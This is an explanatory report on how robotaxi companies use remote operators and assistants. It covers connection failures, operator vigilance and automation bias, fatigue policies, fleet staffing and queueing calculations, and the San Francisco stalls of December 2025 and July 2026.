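One safeguard is to give each answer an expiry time. May Mobility's letter mentions controls that block expired commands, though it lists them under cybersecurity and gives no time limit. The right limit would depend on the question. An answer about a traffic light would need to expire much sooner than one about a parked van.

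### When the connection degrades or fails

A vehicle has to detect a lost connection by itself, since any warning from the operations centre would have to travel over the same connection. It can listen for heartbeats (messages that arrive at regular intervals) and measure how old they are. Operators are less reliable at noticing a slow link. Most of Jernberg and Andersson's uninformed participants did not recognise delays of up to 289 ms. Waymo monitors its connections but also instructs agents to escalate if significant latency occurs.

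Mobile connections can drop briefly, for instance when a car moves from one mast to the next. A car that reacted to every gap would stop often, so designers can allow a grace period before it acts. In remote driving the grace period has to be very short, because at 10 mph the car travels 4.5 m each second with nobody steering. An ADS driving by itself can wait much longer. None of the seven companies told the senator how long its vehicles wait.

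When the connection fails, what the car does depends on who was driving. A remotely driven car has to brake or hand control to its own software. One research concept, the free corridor, shows the operator the path along which the car would brake if the connection failed, so that the operator can keep that path clear. A car under remote assistance is already being driven by its ADS and can continue alone to a suitable stopping place, as Waymo's cars do. According to Motional's letter, its cars can drive safely without a link but stop anyway, partly so that the company can keep track of its fleet.

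Stopping immediately is not always the safer choice when a car loses its connection. A car that loses its signal in a tunnel and stops there may block the tunnel and stay out of contact. If it continues, it may regain the signal, but until then no one at the operations centre can see or help it. Waymo reassigns requests to another centre when one fails, but this helps only if the car can still reach the network.

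The senator's office takes these stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on timely information from operators. The ADS may still be able to avoid collisions without a link, as the companies claim, but losing the connection matters most once the car has stopped and needs help to move again. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, mapped the process with experts in vehicle automation, fleet operation and mobile communications. In their scheme, a car that stops by itself sends an automatic request to an operator. If the network is too poor for the operator to enter a new manoeuvre, the car stays where it is, and a field worker may have to drive or remove it. If the request does not get through either, the result is a silent stall. An outage can cause this in many cars at once, as happened in Wuhan.

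### Why a remote stop button is not enough

Wolf and colleagues class an emergency stop button as *remote intervention*, in which the operator overrides the vehicle without driving it. Their scheme assumes that the vehicle always reaches its minimal risk condition safely. They write that an emergency stop would be necessary without that assumption.

But a remote button is slow. If the network delay is 250 ms in each direction and an attentive operator takes one second to react, the command reaches the car 1.5 seconds after the danger appears. At 35 mph, the car travels about 23 m before it begins to brake. Reducing the delay to 150 ms in each direction saves only 3 m.

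Distraction adds to the delay. In research led by Newcastle University, a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds (*Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time*, 2024). At 35 mph, the vehicle travels a further 83 m before the driver reacts.

The remote stop button also stops working when the connection fails. Engineers can reverse the logic, so that the car stops when it no longer receives a regular "continue" signal. The car then stops if the connection is lost, but it also stops in every long gap in coverage, wherever it is. This design also does not help when the signal continues but the operator has not noticed a hazard. Emergency braking therefore has to work on board, without waiting for a person. A remote button is more useful for problems that develop over many seconds, such as a car heading towards a closed road, if someone is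 watching the car.

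## Why remote operators miss things

Even with a perfect connection, a remote operator can look at a stalled car and see nothing wrong. The likely mistakes depend on the role. A supervisor who watches cars for hours becomes less alert and comes to trust the software. A decider, who looks at a car only after it sends a request, is alert but doesn't know what happened before the request.

Shi and colleagues use a standard model of human information processing to describe operators. The model runs from sensing through perception and decision to action. Selective attention, such as where the eyes point, comes before conscious perception, so an operator who is looking away from a car never reaches a decision about it.

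### Watching for rare events

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals *vigilance*. They began to study it because radar operators in the Second World War missed submarines towards the end of long watches. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer made a double jump, and participants had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

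Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that the task is so dull that the mind wanders, and others that sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Expectation also plays a part, because people who rarely see a signal demand stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory gives the level of evidence that would keep the total cost of errors lowest. An operator should report a stall only if what is on the screen is at least β times as likely with a stalled car as with a normal one, where

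β = (P(normal) / P(stalled)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If one stopped car in 1,000 is stalled, and missing it is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, then β is 999/100, or about 10. An operator who has watched hundreds of cars drive off by themselves therefore has a good reason to wait a little longer before acting, even after a rest break.

Mary "Missy" Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, and her team measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that it fell on average after about 20 minutes, even though the participants were doing the driving themselves. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of attention, and she did not say whether the participants also missed more hazards.

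Companies can avoid this decline by not asking anyone to keep watch, which is Waymo's approach, but then operators are unlikely to notice a car that stalls without sending a request for help. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but like Waymo's, they get involved with a particular car only when it sends a request.

### Trusting automation that rarely fails

Operators also miss things because of over-trust, or *automation complacency*. People check a system less often when it has been working well. This is reasonable if they have other things to do, but it means they are least likely to be checking when a rare failure occurs.

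In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied how well people monitor automation in a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

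These results suggest that complacency depends on competition for attention as well as on trust, and that it will get worse as driving software improves. The automation in the experiment missed at least one fault in eight, whereas an operator of a mature robotaxi service might go weeks without seeing a serious error.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash,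 and relied on the operator to brake in those cases. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's own braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards it for an extended period. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Four days later, a police officer who drove the same car past the site at 5 mph could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. At the 45 mph the car had been doing, it would have taken almost ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer knew what to look for, so the test overstates how early an ordinary driver would have seen the person,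 but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. In the autumn of 2017, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one so it could run more cars. The second person had sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, mainly to label events, but had also served as a second observer.

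Uber already prohibited operators from using phones and had a camera that could have shown violations, but managers reviewed the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. Her employer had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

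After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, down from ten, and required a break after two.

### What changes when the supervisor is remote

Unlike a supervisor in the car, a remote supervisor can't feel the car brake and isn't at personal risk in a crash, so they have less to prompt them to look up. They also see the road through cameras and after a delay. In Tempe, the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact would have been enough for an attentive person in the car. For a remote supervisor, network delay would have used up part of that time. A distracted one could have lost nearly all of it, given the average delay of 5.3 seconds in the Newcastle study.

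A remote operator may have several cars on the screen, so watching one means neglecting the others. But an employer can supervise operators in a shared room more easily than a person alone in a car at night. Motional and Zoox have supervisors who can step in while operators work, and May Mobility records its operators' screens.

The Tempe crash is less relevant to remote assistance, where the car has to avoid collisions by itself. A remote agent who looks away when no requests are waiting probably does no harm. If a request is waiting, the car stays stopped for longer, which can still be serious if it is blocking an ambulance.

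### Entering a scene cold

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds it up over the whole trip, but a remote agent has to build it from nothing when opening a request.

In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people take to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars they had seen on a top-down view of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their memory of the layout improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

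These participants expected a memory test, and remote agents usually have an easier task. Someone who only has to say whether a traffic light is red doesn't need to know where every car is. But agents who answer as quickly as Waymo's have little time to understand a complicated scene. They might answer the car's question correctly without noticing that it was the wrong question.

Remote operators find a stall particularly hard to recognise when they haven't seen what happened before they joined. At a single moment, a car behind a parked lorry looks much like a car behind a lorry queuing at a light. A person who had been watching would know that the lorry hadn't moved through three green lights. An operator could get the same information from a speeded-up replay of the previous few minutes.

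### Missing sound, motion and touch

An operator whose workstation has no outside sound may think a street is calm while drivers stuck behind the vehicle are honking. Drone pilots have a similar problem. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, Mitchell Bannink, an airline pilot and the chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, says that a remote pilot cannot hear the rush of wind that reveals a dive. A remote car operator also cannot feel a wheel climb a kerb or roll over an object.

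One response is to replace the missing sensations with artificial ones. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 postgraduate students and research staff aged 24 to 35. Each person monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using three large screens, the vest, or both, three times each way for each vehicle. Each time, the vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles then converged on it at 15 metres per second. The vest showed the direction of each approaching vehicle with a one-second buzz.

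After every trial, participants rated their awareness and workload. The awareness score is the sum of their ratings of understanding and available attention, minus their ratings of how demanding the situation was, and can range from −23 to 67.

| Vehicle and display | Awareness (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car, screens only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car, vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
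| Car, screens and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone, screens only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone, screens and vest | 21.5 | 5.8 |

People had lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone than with the car. Hazards could come at the drone from 14 positions on three levels, but at the car from only eight, so the number of positions may explain the difference as much as the type of vehicle does. The vest significantly improved awareness without significantly changing workload, whether or not the screens were on. In all six conditions, people who found the situation more demanding also reported a higher workload, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90.

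Oddly, people with blank screens rated their awareness higher than people who could see the video, probably because the score measures how informed people feel. Three clear buzzes give a simpler picture than four camera views, with less room for doubt. The participants also reported the number, position and order of the hazards, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, so their results do not show whether the vest made anyone more accurate.

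The vest also depended on a simulator that had the location of every hazard. On a real road, the car's software would have to detect a hazard before it could trigger a buzz. The vest could help an operator who had overlooked something the software had detected, but it would not buzz for a hazard or a stall that the software had missed.

### Switching between vehicles

An agent at a busy centre may help a car on a narrow street in one city and then one on a wide road in another. The agent can still have details of the previous scene in mind, such as which lane was closed or which way the car was facing. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell measured a simple form of this effect in 1995, when they had people alternate between classifying letters and classifying digits. People were slower just after each switch. More time to prepare shortened this delay but did not remove it.

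The delay in that experiment was a fraction of a second, which hardly matters when a car is stopped. Acting on the wrong assumption about the controls is more dangerous. In April 2006, the pilot of a US border-patrol drone moved to a neighbouring console after his own froze. One lever on that console adjusted the camera when the camera operator was using it, but controlled the engine when the pilot was. The lever was in the position that cut off the fuel, and the pilot had not followed the checklist for matching the controls before switching. The drone lost power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

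Remote assistance may be less prone to this error because its tools offer fewer commands and every agent in a company can use the same screen. The risk rises when one centre supports several vehicle types, or when a command such as "continue" has different effects in different situations. Wang and colleagues' participants monitored both a car and a drone, but in separate groups of trials with breaks between them, so the experiment did not measure the effect of switching suddenly from one vehicle to the other.

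### Agreeing with the prompt

When software proposes an answer, people tend to accept it even if better evidence is in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this *automation bias* in 1999, using students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

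Both errors have counterparts in remote assistance. Agents at May Mobility and Motional approve plans that the car proposes, and they might accept a bad one because it is already on the screen. An agent might also assume that a car is fine because it hasn't requested help, which would let a silent stall continue.

Colley and colleagues' participants found it easiest to choose between ready-made routes, but this method may therefore also encourage agreement the most. Their experiment could not show this because it assumed a usable route. Asking a neutral question should reduce the bias but does not prevent mistakes. In Austin, the agent wrongly answered "No" to the question about the school bus.

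A company could ask agents to judge the scene before they see the car's proposal. This would take longer, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake could injure someone.

### From the laboratory to the operations centre

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers in short sessions. The participants knew that researchers were watching them and that something would happen. In Wang and colleagues' study, every trial included a hazard and a sound announced it, so the experiment cannot show what happens after three quiet hours. The researchers leave open whether their results apply to slower monitoring tasks, longer sessions or real workplaces.

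Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the problem. Mackworth's clock test was deliberately monotonous, while remote agents see varied scenes and can talk to supervisors. As agents gain experience, they might read scenes faster but could also become more complacent.

It is reasonable to expect remote operators to get worse at detecting stalls during a long watch and to trust the vehicles more with every uneventful trip, because these effects are not specific to driving. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often operators will make mistakes. A 25% miss rate on a clock test, for example, does not mean that a remote operator will miss a quarter of all stalls.

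### Lessons from military drone crews

Cummings studied drone crews as a doctoral student, sitting beside the operators in their trailers. She sees robotaxi companies repeating many of the military's early mistakes, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*.

She concluded that too much work and too little are both dangerous. Drone crews could be overwhelmed when they monitored many aircraft in a crisis, and they grew bored and less alert when nothing was happening. Giving each operator more cars to monitor might relieve the boredom, but it leaves less attention for an emergency.

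Cummings says confusing controls cause errors that look like carelessness. In one case, a crew that meant to launch a missile shut down their drone's engine instead. She warns that some companies control automated shuttle buses with off-the-shelf video game controllers, which can leave people unsure what a button will do in the current mode. She says this confusion contributed to a recent crash in Orlando.

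The military also had to work out what skills remote operators needed. Cummings (2010) compared the Army and the Air Force, which flew the same drones. The Army trained its operators in about ten weeks and had them command the aircraft by pointing and clicking. The Air Force required two years of pilot training and let its pilots fly with a joystick, which was difficult because of the delay in the connection. She attributed the longer training to the Air Force's pilot culture rather than the demands of the work.

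Her remaining lessons are about delay and emergencies. Some military drones fly to a safe area or land on their own when they lose contact, and she argues that robotaxis need equally good plans.

A drone crew may follow one aircraft for hours, while a Waymo agent typically spends seconds with a car, so the warning about boredom applies mainly to people who monitor continuously. But anyone who can send a command can be misled by confusing controls. The Army's example supports the industry's preference for advising cars rather than driving them remotely, although it does not show that an agent needs little training to judge a street scene.

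### What companies do about fatigue and distraction

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how they manage fatigue and distraction. Interiano, replying for Aurora, said its remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo also gave details.

| Company | Working hours | Breaks | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, always away from the workstation | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
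| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Phones out of reach, no general web browsing |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Software that looks for signs of inattention |
| Waymo | For example, 5 am to 2 pm or 9 pm to 6 am | Agents can log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor |

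Aurora also trains its staff to manage fatigue, lets them take time off for it and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. Before each shift, May Mobility's agents fill in a questionnaire on whether they are well rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. Waymo has a wellness programme that assesses mental overload. Zoox wrote that its staff take regular breaks, and Nuro described a fatigue programme in general terms, but neither gave hours. Motional mentioned neither shift lengths nor fatigue in its letter.

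The measures are sensible, and some have support from research, but none of the companies provided data showing that they work. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. That is far more rest than any of these companies described, though their agents do not watch for signals continuously.

Aurora's shifts raise the most doubt because they are long and some run through the night, when people are normally less alert. Waiting 12 hours for occasional requests may be less tiring than watching video for 12 hours, but agents could be least prepared for an urgent request at the end of a quiet night shift. That depends on how many requests arrive and when agents take breaks, neither of which Aurora disclosed.

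The Tempe crash shows that a questionnaire can miss risks. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, alcohol and drugs as factors, so the operator could truthfully have given the right answers to May Mobility's two questions. May Mobility's phone rule goes further than Uber's did, because it keeps phones out of reach and managers observe agents during their shifts.

Whether operators report their own fatigue also depends on how the employer responds. At May Mobility, taking an operator off duty for fatigue is not a disciplinary action. Tesla does not require operators to keep working if they report symptoms, but it has warned that "drowsy or fatigued driving" can lead to dismissal. Operators who fear losing their jobs may not report fatigue.

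The companies probably have the records to test their measures. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and speed, and May Mobility regularly examines a database of its agents' interactions. They could compare error rates in the first and last hours of a shift, or before and after breaks. To find errors that nobody noticed at the time, they could mix in simulated requests with known answers, including some in which the car proposes a bad plan. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

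## How many vehicles one operator can cover, and what happens when many ask at once

A remote operator can normally help only one car at a time, so the number of cars a company can run with a given staff depends on how often the cars need help and how long each answer takes. Staffing that is adequate on average can fall short when a single event makes hundreds of cars send the same request, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

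### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one operator can handle *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked it out in the early 2000s from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a vehicle can work without attention, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it going again. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator has time to help NT/IT others. Counting the first vehicle as well gives

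fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If each car sends a request after 30 minutes of driving and each answer takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle 1,800/30 + 1 = 61 cars.

This result requires every request to arrive at the moment the operator finishes the previous one. In practice cars have to wait, so Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time (WT) in a 2008 study of drone control:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

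A 30-second wait for attention doubles the time each car is out of action, and fan-out drops to 1,800/60 + 1 = 31.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguished between a vehicle waiting while the operator works out its situation, waiting while the operator is busy with other vehicles, and waiting because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. In their simulations, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. Even when highly automated drones needed a person only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36%. A car in a silent stall waits for the third reason, with no upper limit on how long.

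The two formulas measure different things. With 61 cars, the operator has no spare time. With 31 cars and a 30-second wait, an average of one car is out of action at any moment. A company that considers only wages will prefer the first number, but drivers stuck behind the cars have more reason to care about the second.

### Why averages mislead

Requests arrive in clumps, even when nothing unusual is happening. The table below shows the results of a standard queueing model for a single operator, assuming each car drives for an average of 30 minutes between requests, requests come at random, and answers take 30 seconds on average but vary widely.

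| Cars per operator | Average wait | Cars out of action at any moment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 | 27 seconds | 0.9 |
| 43 | 54 seconds | 1.9 |
| 61 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 6.2 |

A shared pool of operators does much better at the same ratio. Take 3,000 cars and 70 agents, or 43 cars per agent. These are Waymo's numbers from February 2026, but the request rate and the answer time are still assumptions. The cars send 100 requests a minute and each takes half a minute, which makes 50 agents' worth of work. For a load *a* and *c* agents, the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait:

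P(wait) = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c−a).

With a = 50 and c = 70, about 0.5% of requests have to wait, and those wait 1.5 seconds on average. If each agent looked after a fixed group of 43 cars instead, about two in three requests would come in while the agent was busy. The pool is better because a free agent can take the next request while a colleague deals with a difficult one.

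The margin disappears quickly as the load increases. If the fleet grew to 4,000 cars with the same 70 agents and the same request rate per car, nearly 60% of requests would wait, although the average wait would be only about five seconds.

Now suppose the original 3,000 cars send 50% more requests, or 150 a minute. The 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. A backlog would also grow if requests stayed at 100 a minute but each took 45 seconds to answer, because that would require 75 agents.

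This calculation holds the request rate at 150 a minute, which is too simple for a fleet of fixed size. A waiting car sends no further requests, and in this example that alone would level off the backlog at about 130 cars. But on a real street, a stopped car can also block other robotaxis, which may then need help themselves, adding to the backlog.

The Erlang formula also assumes that requests are independent. The 20 spare agents in the example are more than enough for chance variation, which typically raises or lowers the number of agents needed by about seven. They protect much less against an event that affects many cars at once, and data from ordinary days will not show how large such an event could be.

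### What the companies disclose

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, 2026). The number of vehicles in service per agent was probably lower, since some of the fleet would have been charging or parked. The ratio is also out of date, because the fleet has since grown by about a third. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule.

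Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. The ratio partly supports this, because 70 agents can attend to at most 2.3% of the cars at once. But it is weak evidence of how often the cars need an answer. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles and provided 400,000 rides a week, so the staffing would allow up to one answer every 2.8 miles, or 3.5 per ride. The real rate could be far below this limit, but the published figures are not enough to determine how far.

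None of the seven companies disclosed its intervention rate to Senator Markey. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate changes too fast for past results to be a guide, and that any figure would be misleading without a standard measure. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

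Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. It added that requests per mile have fallen materially, so the need for agents does not grow in proportion to the distance driven. This is plausible, and it would make the 4,000-car example above too pessimistic, but outsiders cannot check it. May Mobility's complaint about comparability is fair, since a company that counts every precautionary question will look worse than one that counts only the answers its cars used. The companies could address this by publishing both counts with their definitions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that lawmakers and the public need the request rate to judge how autonomous the cars are. For staffing, the peak rate and the longest waits matter more than the average.

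An older figure comes from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. That corresponds to a fan-out of 25 to 50, but Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, presumably to leave room for peaks in requests.

Information about stoppages is also scarce. Waymo reports them to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. But the public versions of these reports conceal how long the stoppages lasted and where cars stopped away from the kerb, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion article by a climate campaigner. Waymo did voluntarily release some of its stoppage data for the day of the blackout.

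### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer.

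In its filing of 30 January to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First signal failures detected; cars have no notable problems for the next few hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
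| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Some stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, and others stood in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them, according to Fortune. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published a few days later, Waymo acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and that the delays had added to congestion. Waymo also said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

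Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the blackout area at some point, according to the filing. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The vehicles recorded 1,593 stoppages, an average of almost two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stoppages with vehicles.

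The 1,593 stops are an uncertain measure of the backlog. Waymo noted that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it could not tell without expert review whether each car had needed help. The total omits shorter waits and counts a two-minute stop at the kerb the same as an hour in front of a fire engine. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

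According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters met blockages on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo mentioned only two cars that first responders had moved by hand and declined to speculate about responders' wider experience. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed answers on the hotline that first responders use to report a stuck car. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour.

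The public figures are not enough to fully explain the backlog. If each answer took 30 seconds, as assumed earlier, 70 agents could answer one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. Much longer delays would mean that the cars sent repeated requests, the answers took longer, or fewer agents were available for this type of question. Waymo has not published the number of requests, the number of agents on duty that evening or the waiting times. At the hearing it also declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles in operation, although it had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

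The queue would also have grown because cars that needed confirmation at a dark signal waited for agents to clear their requests one by one. Cars usually resolve most requests themselves.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce requests. The company told the hearing that it had also introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline dispatchers more training. These measures target the failure Waymo described, but they have not been publicly tested in a comparable blackout.

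### Was the Fourth of July 2026 the same problem?

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some drivers were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (SlashGear, 2026) put the number of stalled cars at around a dozen, but *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (KQED, 2026) reported that more than 30 had become stuck in the only parking area for the show.

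The stated causes differed from those in December. According to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while idling, and crews towed them. Waymo did not mention a surge in requests or a shortage of agents. More agents could have suggested ways around an obstacle, but they could not have cleared a full street or recharged a battery.

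In more than one account, a stopped robotaxi held up the robotaxis behind it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car at Lake and Arguello streets left a line of other robotaxis behind it that did not drive around it. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that he had seen such chain reactions, and that when the first car in a line cannot determine how to proceed, "the rest turn into paperweights". It is not clear whether the cars behind the disabled Waymo had requested help and were waiting for an answer, or had sent no request because they classified it as ordinary traffic.

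On the available evidence, the July disruption was mainly a problem of traffic and batteries, while the December one involved a documented overload of remote assistance. An unreported backlog of requests in July is still possible, because Waymo has not published its request volumes for that night. In both cases, a single event disabled many cars at once, so a plan that assumes cars break down independently would have failed.

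### Ways to handle a surge

Waymo's main response to the blackout was to reduce the number of confirmations. This gives operators less work, and it makes sense when the car's own answer is usually right. A signal that looks dark to a camera might be working but hidden by glare. If the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, the signal is much more likely to be off, and a person adds little by confirming it. The car still has to check that the junction is clear, and its map of the outage has to be current. But a company might also remove questions that had helped operators catch errors. Before dropping a type of question, it could compare operators' past answers with what the software would have done alone.

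Adding staff is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. In the example with 150 requests a minute, six more agents would stop the backlog from growing indefinitely. To bring the chance of waiting back to 0.5%, the company would need about 99 agents, 29 more than it had. The extra agents would be idle most of the time unless they had other work they could leave at short notice. Aurora has already trained some of its vehicle operators as remote assistants, and staff with both skills could form a reserve. Cummings told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In San Francisco, Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, which was long enough to call people in. An earthquake would come without warning, and extra agents cannot help if the requests do not get through, as in Wuhan.

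Priority rules cannot shorten the queue, but they can let urgent requests skip it. Suppose that 10% of the 150 requests a minute are urgent and agents always take these first. An urgent request then waits less than a second, because one of the 70 agents becomes free roughly every 0.4 seconds. After half an hour of overload, a new ordinary request waits 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 9 seconds without priority rules. This is a very good trade if the system can identify urgent requests. A car may be unable to detect that it is blocking an ambulance two streets away, so the first-responder hotline needs its own staff and a direct route to the front of the queue.

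The order in which operators answer requests also matters when robotaxis block each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some cars might have to move before others could, which is hard to arrange when remote assistance treats each car separately. An operator who takes the oldest request first could give permission to a car that has no room to move.

Giving one answer to the whole fleet avoids much of this work. Confirming once for each of the 829 cars would take almost seven agent-hours at 30 seconds apiece, whereas one supervisor can mark a blackout on a map in minutes. But a wrong answer for a whole district could affect hundreds of cars, while the wrong "No" in Austin sent one car past a school bus. Companies should share only facts that are true everywhere in the area, such as the loss of power, and leave local ones, such as whether a crossing is clear,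 to each car or its agent. The shared answer needs an expiry time because the power will come back at different times on different streets.

Keeping vehicles out of an affected area reduces requests and leaves fewer cars to block the road. This would probably have helped most in July, since Waymo knew the date and place of the fireworks in advance, even if some road closures were unplanned. In December, the company suspended rides 55 minutes after requests surged. At the rate of overload in the earlier example, that delay would leave 550 cars waiting. An automatic rule could have stopped new trips into the area as soon as waiting times passed a limit, while staff worked out the cause.

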